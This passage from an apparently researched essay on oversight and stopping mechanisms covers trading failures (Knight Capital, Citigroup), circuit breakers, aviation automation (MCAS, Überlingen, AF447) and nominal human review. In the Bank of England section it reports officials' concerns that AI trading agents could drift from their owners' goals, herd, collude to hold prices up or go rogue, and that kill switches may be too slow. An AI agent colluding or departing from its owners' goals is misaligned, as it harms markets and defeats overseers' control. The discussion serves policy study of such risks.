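Once trading began, staff tried to repair the router while it was running. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it before looking for the cause. Disconnecting it would have cut off customers, but would have cost much less than the $10 million a minute Knight was losing.

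An automatic limit would have been faster than any of them. The unwanted trades went into an account whose total positions were supposed to stay below $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. By the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. At its average pace of trading, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Since 2011 the SEC had required brokers to check their orders automatically, and it fined Knight $12 million in the first case it brought under that rule.

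Cancelling orders, as in the EU's Article 12, would have helped Knight less than it seems, because most of its orders turned into trades almost immediately. The router also kept sending new orders, so Knight needed to stop the router as well.

### 711 warnings at Citigroup

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader mistakenly typed the figure into the field for the number of units, creating an order worth $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, described what followed in notices they published in May 2024.

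Citigroup's software blocked $255 billion of the order. For the rest, it showed a pop-up window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader was allowed to dismiss the window without reading further, and did. The remaining $189 billion then went to a program designed to sell it in portions over the day.

At that moment the trader had all the information needed to see the mistake, and the right and the means to stop it, but was not paying attention, like the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Reading 711 warnings at once is hardly easier than reading one.

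Citigroup's monitoring staff were the second line of defence. Their systems raised alerts, but the regulators found that the firm took too long to pass them on. The trader noticed and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after it had started. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and some European share indices had dropped sharply for a few minutes.

The mistake cost the firm $48 million, and the two fines came to about £62 million. The loss could have been far larger, but the program had sold less than 1% of what it had received, because its designers had made it sell slowly to avoid moving prices. That gave the trader time that nobody at Knight had. The regulators objected most to Citigroup's lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole order. A warning leaves the decision with the person who has just made the mistake, while a block at, say, $10 billion would have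 stopped the order without anyone having to notice it. But a firm must choose the limit in advance, and a limit set too low will stop large orders that customers want.

### Halts that spread, and halts that came too soon

On the morning of August 24, 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the US price bands paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, by the SEC's count. Most were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Such a fund normally stays close to the value of its basket, because trading firms buy it when it costs less than the basket and sell the shares inside it. When some of those shares were paused, the firms could not sell them or tell what the basket was worth. The firms cut back their trading, the funds fell too, and the bands paused them as well. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 was briefly down by about a quarter,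 while the index was down about 5%.

Bourgaize Murray, in *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday*, reports that stock-index futures had their own limits, which halted trading several times, at falls of 5% before the market opened and 7% later. WatersTechnology's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers After Black Monday* reports that standing offers to trade vanished before the opening and in the hour after it, and that nobody had complained about how the halts worked technically. Each halt did what its rule required, but a thousand separate pauses in products whose prices depend on one another caused trouble. Some funds hit the upper edge of their price bands as they recovered, because the bands were still centred on the false low price. The exchanges later changed how a stock reopens, so that a pause continues, with a wider range of permitted prices, while orders remain badly unbalanced.

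In China, from January 4, 2016, a 5% fall in the main share index stopped all trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day. On January 7 it fell 5% within 12 minutes of the opening, then reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed, closing the market for the day. That evening the regulator withdrew the rule, saying that it had done more harm than good.

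In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% halt stopped the US stock market on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, three of those times within six minutes of the opening. On the first three days the index kept falling after the halt and ended 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0% below the previous day's close. It never reached the 13% threshold, although it came close on March 16. A halt is meant to give people time to find buyers and let trading resume in an orderly way, not to prevent a fall that the news justifies. Trading did resume each time, which is some evidence that halts work, but not the proof that popular guides such as Backpack Learn's *Circuit Breakers & Volatility Controls* take the episode to be.

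### Does an expected halt speed up selling?

Critics of halts argue that a threshold attracts the price towards it, which economists call the magnet effect. The argument has four steps:

1. Someone who wants to sell shares loses out if trading stops first.
2. The closer the price comes to the threshold, the likelier a halt becomes.
3. People who would have waited therefore sell now.
4. Their selling pushes the price to the threshold.

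The third step depends on how much an investor expects to lose if a halt stops her from selling. Suppose she holds $1 million of shares, and selling in a hurry means accepting 1% less, or $10,000. She thinks there is an even chance of a halt. If the halt would close the market until the next day and she expects prices to open 4% lower, waiting costs her $20,000 on average, so she sells. If it would last 15 minutes and she expects to lose 0.5%, waiting costs her $2,500 on average, so she keeps her shares.

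This fits the difference between China and the United States. After the first Chinese halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop everyone from trading for the rest of the day. In the US, the next halt is six percentage points further down and also lasts 15 minutes. Something similar to the Chinese case had happened in New York on October 27, 1997, when the thresholds were close together and the second one closed the market. Prices reached the second threshold about 25 minutes after trading resumed from the first halt.

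These cases do not by themselves show a magnet effect, because a price near the threshold has already been falling and may have kept falling for the same reasons. To show the effect, researchers have to compare the fall with what would have happened under another rule. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing made this comparison with a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In the model, the prospect of a halt lowers prices, makes them swing more as they near the threshold and raises the chance that they reach it. But these results depend on how the model assumes investors behave.

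Evidence from real trading is mixed. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits on the Taiwan Stock Exchange and found clear evidence that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, which is the one that matters in a crash. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied the pauses for single US stocks introduced after the flash crash. They found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause, and that pauses helped the market find a price, but prices swung more and trading cost more afterwards. A working group set up by the US exchanges reviewed March 2020 and concluded that the market-wide halts had worked as intended, without causing harm. However, the exchanges had designed those halts themselves, and the review covered only four of them, all within ten days.

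*Harmonized circuit breakers* had identified both difficulties years earlier. Halts can affect prices even on days when they aren't triggered, and their costs are hard to measure because they are used so rarely. On present evidence, a halt probably speeds up selling when prices are near the threshold and the halt would stop trading for a long time. The case against short halts with widely spaced thresholds is much weaker.

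### AI trading agents and the Bank of England

All these rules date from a time when trading programs followed instructions that people had written. In 2026 officials at the Bank of England began to ask whether the rules would also work for AI agents that plan and carry out trades themselves. British members of parliament had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in an April letter to the Treasury Committee (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank was running simulations focused on "herding", or agents all doing the same thing at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

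In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers on June 30, Breeden (2026) said that if many agents react alike to the same trigger, they could make a market fall worse, especially if their goals have drifted from those their owners gave them. She thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person to approve everything that agents do. The possible safeguards she mentioned included measures like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

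She raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule. Still, Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, saw a possible change of course after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported that in September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also called for an AI kill switch, without waiting for regulation.

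A circuit breaker is triggered by price, so it works on AI agents as it does on people, and the exchange doesn't need to know who is selling. A kill switch for "faulty AI models" would require someone to decide, while prices are falling, that the models are at fault, when each firm sees only its own agents. Knight's staff could not find the fault in their own router in 45 minutes. A regulator would have to find one across hundreds of firms or stop the agents on suspicion.

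Some members of the Bank of England's advisory group on AI, which includes people from banks and technology companies, doubt that either tool would be enough. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion of agents that act too fast for the usual ways of raising an alarm and stepping in, including kill switches and circuit breakers. This is a strong objection to a switch that a person has to press, but a weaker one to a halt that a computer applies, since the Chicago exchange paused trading in its futures in the middle of a crash that lasted minutes.

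Members also asked what else a kill switch would turn off. A bank might use the same system for trading and payments, so stopping one would block the other. A market can usually stop trading safely for a quarter of an hour, but people still need to buy food and pay wages. Others asked whether AI agents add any dangers beyond those of older trading programs. One answer they discussed was that older programs always respond to the same input in the same way, and AI agents may not. If so, a firm can test an agent thoroughly and still not know what it will do in a crisis.

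To find out, the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, to build a simulated market in which AI agents manage investments. The researchers want to learn what makes agents act alike, whether they make a crisis worse, and which interventions change their behaviour. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes the work, which will also compare the agents with simpler programs that follow fixed rules. The researchers could use such a market to test the magnet effect by moving the threshold and watching whether the agents sell earlier, an experiment that would be hard to run on a real exchange. The results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones that firms eventually use.

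Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, considered how trading agents based on deep learning might make markets less stable in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank did not currently see such a risk to the system as a whole (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This warning is compatible with his 2025 statement, which was about the risk at that time.

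Halts would help with only part of Hall's list. They can interrupt a sudden swing and give buyers time to return, but they cannot make anyone buy. Collusion would not trigger one, because agents that keep prices a little too high cause no crash. Someone would have to look for it in trading records afterwards.

How urgent this is depends on how soon such agents arrive. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited by Seers, found that 52% of finance firms already use AI agents. In trading, however, Breeden said that firms use autonomous AI mostly for research and other low-risk work, though this could change quickly. In November 2026, St. Clair reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders do not expect AI traders soon. They cite the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of personal relationships. Traders know the work, but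 their forecast may be biased because their own jobs are at stake.

Six days after that article appeared, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, whether individually or in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee behind it had also examined what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information. If the traders are right, the Bank has time to test a stopping rule before it needs one. US exchanges adopted market-wide halts only after the 1987 crash, and shared rules for pausing single stocks only after the 2010 crash.

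## Aviation: who has the last word

Unlike a stock exchange, which can stop trading while people find out why prices are falling, an airliner cannot stop in flight. Its closest equivalent to a safe state is controlled flight to a runway, so someone has to keep flying while the crew work out what is wrong. US regulations make the pilot in command the "final authority" over the aircraft and let that pilot break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets worldwide aviation standards, has a similar rule.

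Engineers and regulators have both limited pilots' authority. Some airliners have computers that block certain commands from the pilot. Pilots must also follow a collision-avoidance system even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot push through

In most modern airliners, a computer reads the pilot's control movements and calculates how far to move each surface on the wings and tail. It can therefore keep the aircraft within limits. One important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

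| | Airbus A320 and A330 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Steep turns | The aircraft banks no further than 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. | Beyond 35 degrees the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can push harder. |
| Close to a stall | The computers keep the wing below the stalling angle, even with the stick fully back. | The control column becomes heavy to pull, but the pilot can keep pulling. |

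With Airbus's hard limits, a pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without fear of stalling. Chesley Sullenberger had this protection when he landed an A320 on the Hudson River in 2009, though it also reduced the effect of his last attempt to raise the nose. Supporters of Boeing's soft limits reply that a pilot may need to go beyond what the designers allowed for. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific and pulled out of the dive at about twice the load that an Airbus permits. The dive and recovery damaged the tail, but everyone survived. But an aircraft with hard limits might never have entered the dive.

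Qantas Flight 72 is a harder case for Airbus. On October 7, 2008, the A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people on board when one of its three air data units began to send false readings. Some put the angle of attack at about 50 degrees, far beyond a stall. The flight control computers compared the three units and were designed to respond to a brief spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But they would accept a second spike if it arrived just as that time ran out. This happened on Flight 72, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening.

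The captain pulled back on his stick, and at first nothing happened. The aircraft dropped 650 feet before he regained control, and less than three minutes later it dropped another 400. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously, many because they were not wearing seat belts. The captain had full legal authority and responded correctly, but for a moment he could not override the computers. In an aircraft with soft limits, a pilot could have overridden them by using more force on the controls, although people would probably have been thrown from their seats before anyone could react.

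Australian investigators knew of no other case like it in more than 28 million flight hours on that type of aircraft and its sister model. Nobody can count the stalls that hard limits have prevented, so the two designs are difficult to compare.

Pilots can also get round a hard limit by switching off the units that supply its data. In November 2014 two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position, and the computers rejected the readings from the one that worked. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. Its pilots held it level by keeping the stick back, then consulted technicians on the ground and switched off one of the air data units, which made the computers stop applying the limit. A month later the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to put a similar procedure in their manuals, which gave other crews a way to override the computers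 without having to work it out in the air.

### A machine that outranks the controller

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that contacts the radio transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates when each will be closest. It first warns the pilots of traffic. If the aircraft keep getting closer, it tells the pilots to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate by radio, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

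On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were on converging courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft and others while his colleague took a break. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and a visual collision warning. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried repeatedly to phone him, without getting through.

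| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | The systems on both aircraft warn of traffic. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend. |
| 36 | The Tupolev's system tells its crew to climb, and the Boeing's system tells its crew to descend. |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew again to descend, and quickly. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are following their system, but the controller is busy with another aircraft. |
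| 8 | The Tupolev's system tells its crew to climb faster. |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the machine said to climb, but the crew followed the controller, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller as the main safeguard against collisions, but another passage forbade manoeuvres against the machine's instruction. German investigators found that the international rules were also incomplete and partly contradictory. Japan had asked ICAO to look at the problem after a near-collision in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend while their machine told them to climb. About 100 people were injured when the pilots swerved to avoid the other airliner.

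The aircraft collided at Überlingen because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed the machine. They would probably have stayed apart if both crews had relied on the same source of advice, whichever it was. The controller had given the Boeing no instruction, so without the machine it would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed underneath.

In November 2003 ICAO made the order of priority explicit. Pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system's instruction even if it contradicts the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports that it is following the system's instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

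A single rule for everyone removes the danger of mixed advice, but ICAO could have put the controller first. The arguments for putting the machine first are mainly about time and information. The two systems exchange data directly and update every second, while a controller's radar picture takes several seconds to refresh. The controller also may not know which instructions the crews have received from their systems. Thirty-six seconds is very little time for two crews and a controller to agree on anything by radio.

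The collision-avoidance system cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder has failed, so controllers still keep traffic apart in normal operations. The system also works only if pilots follow its advice. A later version of the software, mandatory in Europe since December 2015, is better at reversing that advice when one crew responds incorrectly. Since 2009, Airbus has also offered autopilots that fly the avoidance manoeuvre while the pilots watch and can take over.

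### What MCAS did and how pilots could stop it

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new, more economical Airbus, the A320neo. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate by pushing the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, the following happened:

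1. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, for up to about ten seconds, and the nose went down.
2. The pilots could tilt it back with electric switches on the control wheel, which interrupted MCAS.
3. Five seconds after they let go of the switches, MCAS started again if the sensor still reported a steep angle.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from tilting the stabiliser against the pilot, but on the MAX this did not stop MCAS. To disable MCAS, pilots had to use two "stabilizer trim cutout" switches beside the engine levers, which cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and then turn a wheel by hand to tilt it. On the previous model, one of these switches cut off only the automatic commands and left the pilots their electric control, whereas either switch on the MAX cut off both.

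Pilots did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful at low speed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing managers approved the redesign in March 2016. Hours later, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

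On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a faulty replacement sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. A third pilot, travelling off duty in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft as Flight 610. They countered MCAS more than 20 times without using the switches, and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

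On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shortly after it left Addis Ababa. The FAA and Boeing had already told airlines to use the cutout switches if the stabiliser moved by itself. The crew did so, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently switched the power back on to use the electric control, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died six minutes after take-off.

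| | Response to MCAS | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Federal guidelines | Pilots respond | Within 4 seconds |
| Boeing test pilot in a simulator, 2012 | He diagnoses the problem and responds | More than 10 seconds |
| Ethiopian crew, 2019 | They begin to tilt the stabiliser back | About 12 seconds |
| Ethiopian crew, 2019 | They cut the power | About 35 seconds |
| Lion Air crew of Flight 610, 2018 | They tilt it back repeatedly | They never cut the power |

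Boeing's analysis had found that a reaction time of more than ten seconds could be catastrophic, and its test pilot had taken longer than that. The company did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to. Real crews also had to deal with several false warnings at once and, unlike a test pilot in a simulator, were not expecting something to go wrong.

Inexperience is not a good explanation for the crashes, since the captains of the two aircraft that crashed each had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Some commentators still blamed the crews, because they had a procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself and one crew had saved its aircraft with it. That rescue, on October 28, depended on a third pilot who happened to be there. The Ethiopian pilots did leave the engines at take-off power, which made the trim wheel harder to turn. Sullenberger told Congress that designers should not build aircraft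 with "inherent flaws that we intend pilots will have to compensate for".

The pilots had the authority to stop MCAS and a switch that could do it, but they lacked information and time. Boeing had considered a light to show that MCAS had failed, but never installed it. A separate alert was meant to show when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning this.

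### How the FAA left more of the checking to Boeing

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it has long let some of the manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. Boeing's employees still did this for the MAX, but the arrangements had changed, mostly in Boeing's favour.

| Date | What changed | Who gained control of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Boeing, which had worked with engineers appointed by the FAA, begins to select and manage them itself. | Boeing |
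| 2012 to 2016 | The FAA leaves a growing share of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. | Boeing |
| October 2018 | Congress passes a law that presses the FAA to delegate more. | Boeing and other manufacturers |
| November 2019 | The FAA takes over the final approval of each new MAX. | The FAA |
| December 2020 | Congress tightens the rules on delegation. | The FAA |
| September 2025 | The FAA lets Boeing give some final approvals again. | Boeing, in part |

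A certification plan sets out how the manufacturer will show that part of an aircraft meets the rules. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated about a third of the MAX's plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated nearly nine in ten. MCAS shows why the steps of this incremental delegation can be dangerous together. The FAA let Boeing handle more of the review while MCAS was still a weak system that rarely acted. Boeing then made it stronger, and the officials who removed it from the manual were relying on the old description.

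The employees who checked Boeing's work for the FAA depended on Boeing for their jobs. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training, and an employee acting for the FAA agreed. In 2015 another of these employees asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. The committee found four cases in which such employees failed to represent the FAA's interests, including their silence about the test pilot's ten-second response.

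Boeing was also in a hurry. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours of testing on the aircraft's electronics to save money. In June 2018 a production supervisor, Ed Pierson, warned the head of the 737 programme that his "internal warning bells" were going off. He testified that when he later suggested pausing production, as the military would, he was told that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

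The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in harsh language, but they drew on about 600,000 pages of records and conceded that not all of these failures broke FAA rules. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations were part of the problem, much as Vaughan found that NASA had approved the damaged shuttle seals under its own procedures.

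The 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and forbids manufacturers to interfere with them. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate checks on new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, including how quickly pilots will react. These rules directly address what went wrong with MCAS, but they will work only if the FAA has enough experts to do the reviews.

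In September 2025, the FAA partly returned a different power to Boeing, that of issuing the certificate each finished aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA had taken over these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Now the agency and Boeing would issue them in alternate weeks, which the FAA said would free its inspectors to watch the production line. The change came less than two years after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX over Oregon because workers had failed to refit its bolts. Alternating weeks has an advantage over a full return, because the FAA can compare the faults its own inspectors find with those Boeing's employees find on similar aircraft.

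### Grounding the 737 MAX

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA could have grounded the MAX. In a December 2018 risk analysis, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It expected pilots who knew about the cutout switches to cope in the meantime, but Ethiopian Flight 302 crashed three months after the analysis.

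Any country can ban an aircraft from its own airspace. Regulators usually wait for the country that certified the aircraft to act first, but this time they did not.

| Date in March 2019 | Who acted | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | China, then Indonesia | Ground the MAX | Two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off. |
| 11 | FAA | Keep it flying | The agency had no data that linked the crashes. |
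| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU | Ground it | The causes might be similar. |
| 13 | Canada | Ground it | Satellite data showed that the two aircraft had moved in similar ways. |
| 13 | United States | Ground it | The FAA cited improved satellite data and evidence from the wreckage. |

China and the United States disagreed on Perez's question of what evidence is enough to justify a halt. For China, the resemblance between the crashes was enough to put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep flying. The FAA wanted data first. Its approach protects airlines from expensive groundings based on coincidence, but passengers bear the risk while investigators look for proof. No MAX crashed during the two days the FAA waited. The FAA did more harm by letting the MAX keep flying after the first crash, when it already knew what MCAS had done.

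The order of March 13 did not state how the MAX could return. Regulators worked out the conditions over the following 20 months, while investigators found further faults. In November 2020 the FAA let the MAX fly again in the United States, provided that airlines met these conditions:

- New software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree.
- MCAS acts only once each time the angle gets too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.
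- The alert for disagreeing sensors works.
- Airlines separate some of the wiring to the stabiliser and make a test flight with each stored aircraft.
- Pilots train in a simulator and have a manual that describes MCAS.

Canada and the EU followed in January 2021 with some requirements of their own, and China approved the changes in December 2021. The changes gave pilots back the information and the means to overrule MCAS. Pilots also no longer had to react within a few seconds to a single faulty sensor, which had been the weakest part of the original design.

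### Control handed back over the Atlantic

Unlike MCAS, which acted when pilots did not want it to, the automation on Air France Flight 447 stopped when the pilots needed it. On June 1, 2009, the A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its speed probes. The autopilot switched itself off, and the flight control computers changed to a mode without the hard limit that normally prevents a stall. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier, so the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and in turbulence.

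The correct response was to keep the nose and engine power roughly where they were, but one pilot pulled the nose up. The speed readings came back within about a minute, but the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

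The stall warning made things worse at the critical point. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then went silent when the stall was deepest, because the computers ignored the angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots. It came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, so he could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem. His colleague also could not feel how far the pilot was pulling back on his stick, because the two sticks on an Airbus do not move together.

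The crew had full authority, working controls and, at the start, enough time. But they did not clearly understand what the aircraft was doing, and French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Bainbridge had described this kind of sudden return to manual work in 1983. The accident also slightly weakens the case for hard limits, because they protect against a pilot's mistake only while the sensors work, and pilots used to them may be less prepared when they disappear.

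### Flying with one pilot in the cockpit

Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, according to Travel Tomorrow. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations. Two pilots would still take off and land. Airlines might need fewer pilots on long flights, which now carry three or four so that they can take turns resting.

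EASA commissioned research into whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. The researchers surveyed pilots and tested crews in A320 and A350 simulators. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They were mainly concerned about how quickly a second person could notice a problem and help.

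- **A pilot who falls ill.** In a 1971 simulator study, the other pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice subtle incapacitation. No single instrument can yet detect every form of it, and a cabin attendant who looks in every 15 minutes would usually notice later.
- **A colleague who has just woken up.** Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have only about 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully, and the resting pilot has to wake up and put on a mask in that time.
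- **Fatigue.** In one experiment 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- **Mistakes that nobody checks.** One pilot flying alone in the simulator chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected this only after the other pilot came back.

Some findings were more favourable. When an engine caught fire soon after a pilot's rest had ended early, crews did as well as after uninterrupted rest, although the returning pilot had been awake for less than three minutes. However, few crews took part, and the fire started after he was already in the cockpit. The manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of the systems under development. The study therefore shows that the case for flying with one pilot is incomplete, but does not rule out flying that way.

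EASA concluded that new cockpit technology, such as systems that monitor a pilot's alertness, must first be shown to work with two pilots on board. This lets engineers see how often a system misses something that the second pilot notices, which they could not do after removing that pilot. The agency had already moved its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). In September 2026 it was also working towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

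Pilots' unions reject the idea. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told ICAO that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot make up for the loss of one pilot. In December 2026 a federation of transport unions joined the pilots' campaign, and one of its leaders called the plans "cost-cutting dressed up as progress" (ITF, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*). The unions are protecting jobs as well as passengers, but their main safety arguments match the researchers' findings. Rutten and his colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and they found no sign of such a change.

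In September 2026, the FAA ended exemptions that had let trained pilots fly alone in some older Cessna Citations, small business jets that otherwise require two pilots. It had found "widespread non-compliance", according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). Of the 14 organisations it reviewed, 13 lost their exemptions or could not renew them because they had broken the conditions or failed to answer the FAA's questions. Some training records were false.

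The FAA also reported that these jets had about twice the accident rate of Citations approved for one pilot (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). Both groups were flying with one pilot, so the comparison does not show that two are safer. The FAA also counted accidents per aircraft rather than per hour flown, so jets that fly more would look more dangerous. Owners' groups have asked for the data and complained that the change took effect with almost no notice. The false and missing records are the stronger reason for the withdrawal, because the FAA had allowed pilots to fly alone on condition that they were properly trained and checked.

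## Decisions about people: the right to overrule without the means

A pilot may have only seconds to overrule a computer, but an official who decides on a benefit or a loan can usually take another day, because the harm begins only when the decision takes effect. Officials run short of time mainly because they have so many cases. Institutions often respond with nominal oversight, in which a named person has the right to overrule a system but lacks the time, information, independence or backing to do so.

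If no person takes part in a decision, the institution has to admit, when asked, that a machine made it. With nominal oversight, it can say that an official or a doctor decided, and can blame that person for a mistake. Someone who receives the decision letter usually can't tell which of the two happened.

### Signs that a review is only nominal

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out conditions for effective review. Most concern whether reviewers are able to interrupt a system, for example whether they have information, time, training and a way to step in. The EDPS adds that reviewers must want to protect the people affected, and that they are not free to overrule a system if they fear consequences for doing so.

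Polish job centres met few of these conditions. From 2014 to 2019, a program sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change a person's category, but they had too many clients and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that advisers changed the category in only 0.58% of cases.

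Spanish police accepted the risk ratings of Viogén, a program for domestic violence cases, 95% of the time. As with the approval rates in Claude Code, that figure alone doesn't show whether the reviewers were careless. To find out, an institution can have other staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the program's answers. If these staff find that the program gets 10% of cases wrong, and the regular reviewers change only 1%, the regular reviewers are correcting at most a tenth of the mistakes.

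The time spent on each case is easier to interpret, because a reviewer who spends five seconds on a ten-page file cannot have read it. It also helps to ask what happens to a reviewer who disagrees. If approval takes one click but an override requires a written explanation and a manager's consent, a busy reviewer has a good reason to approve.

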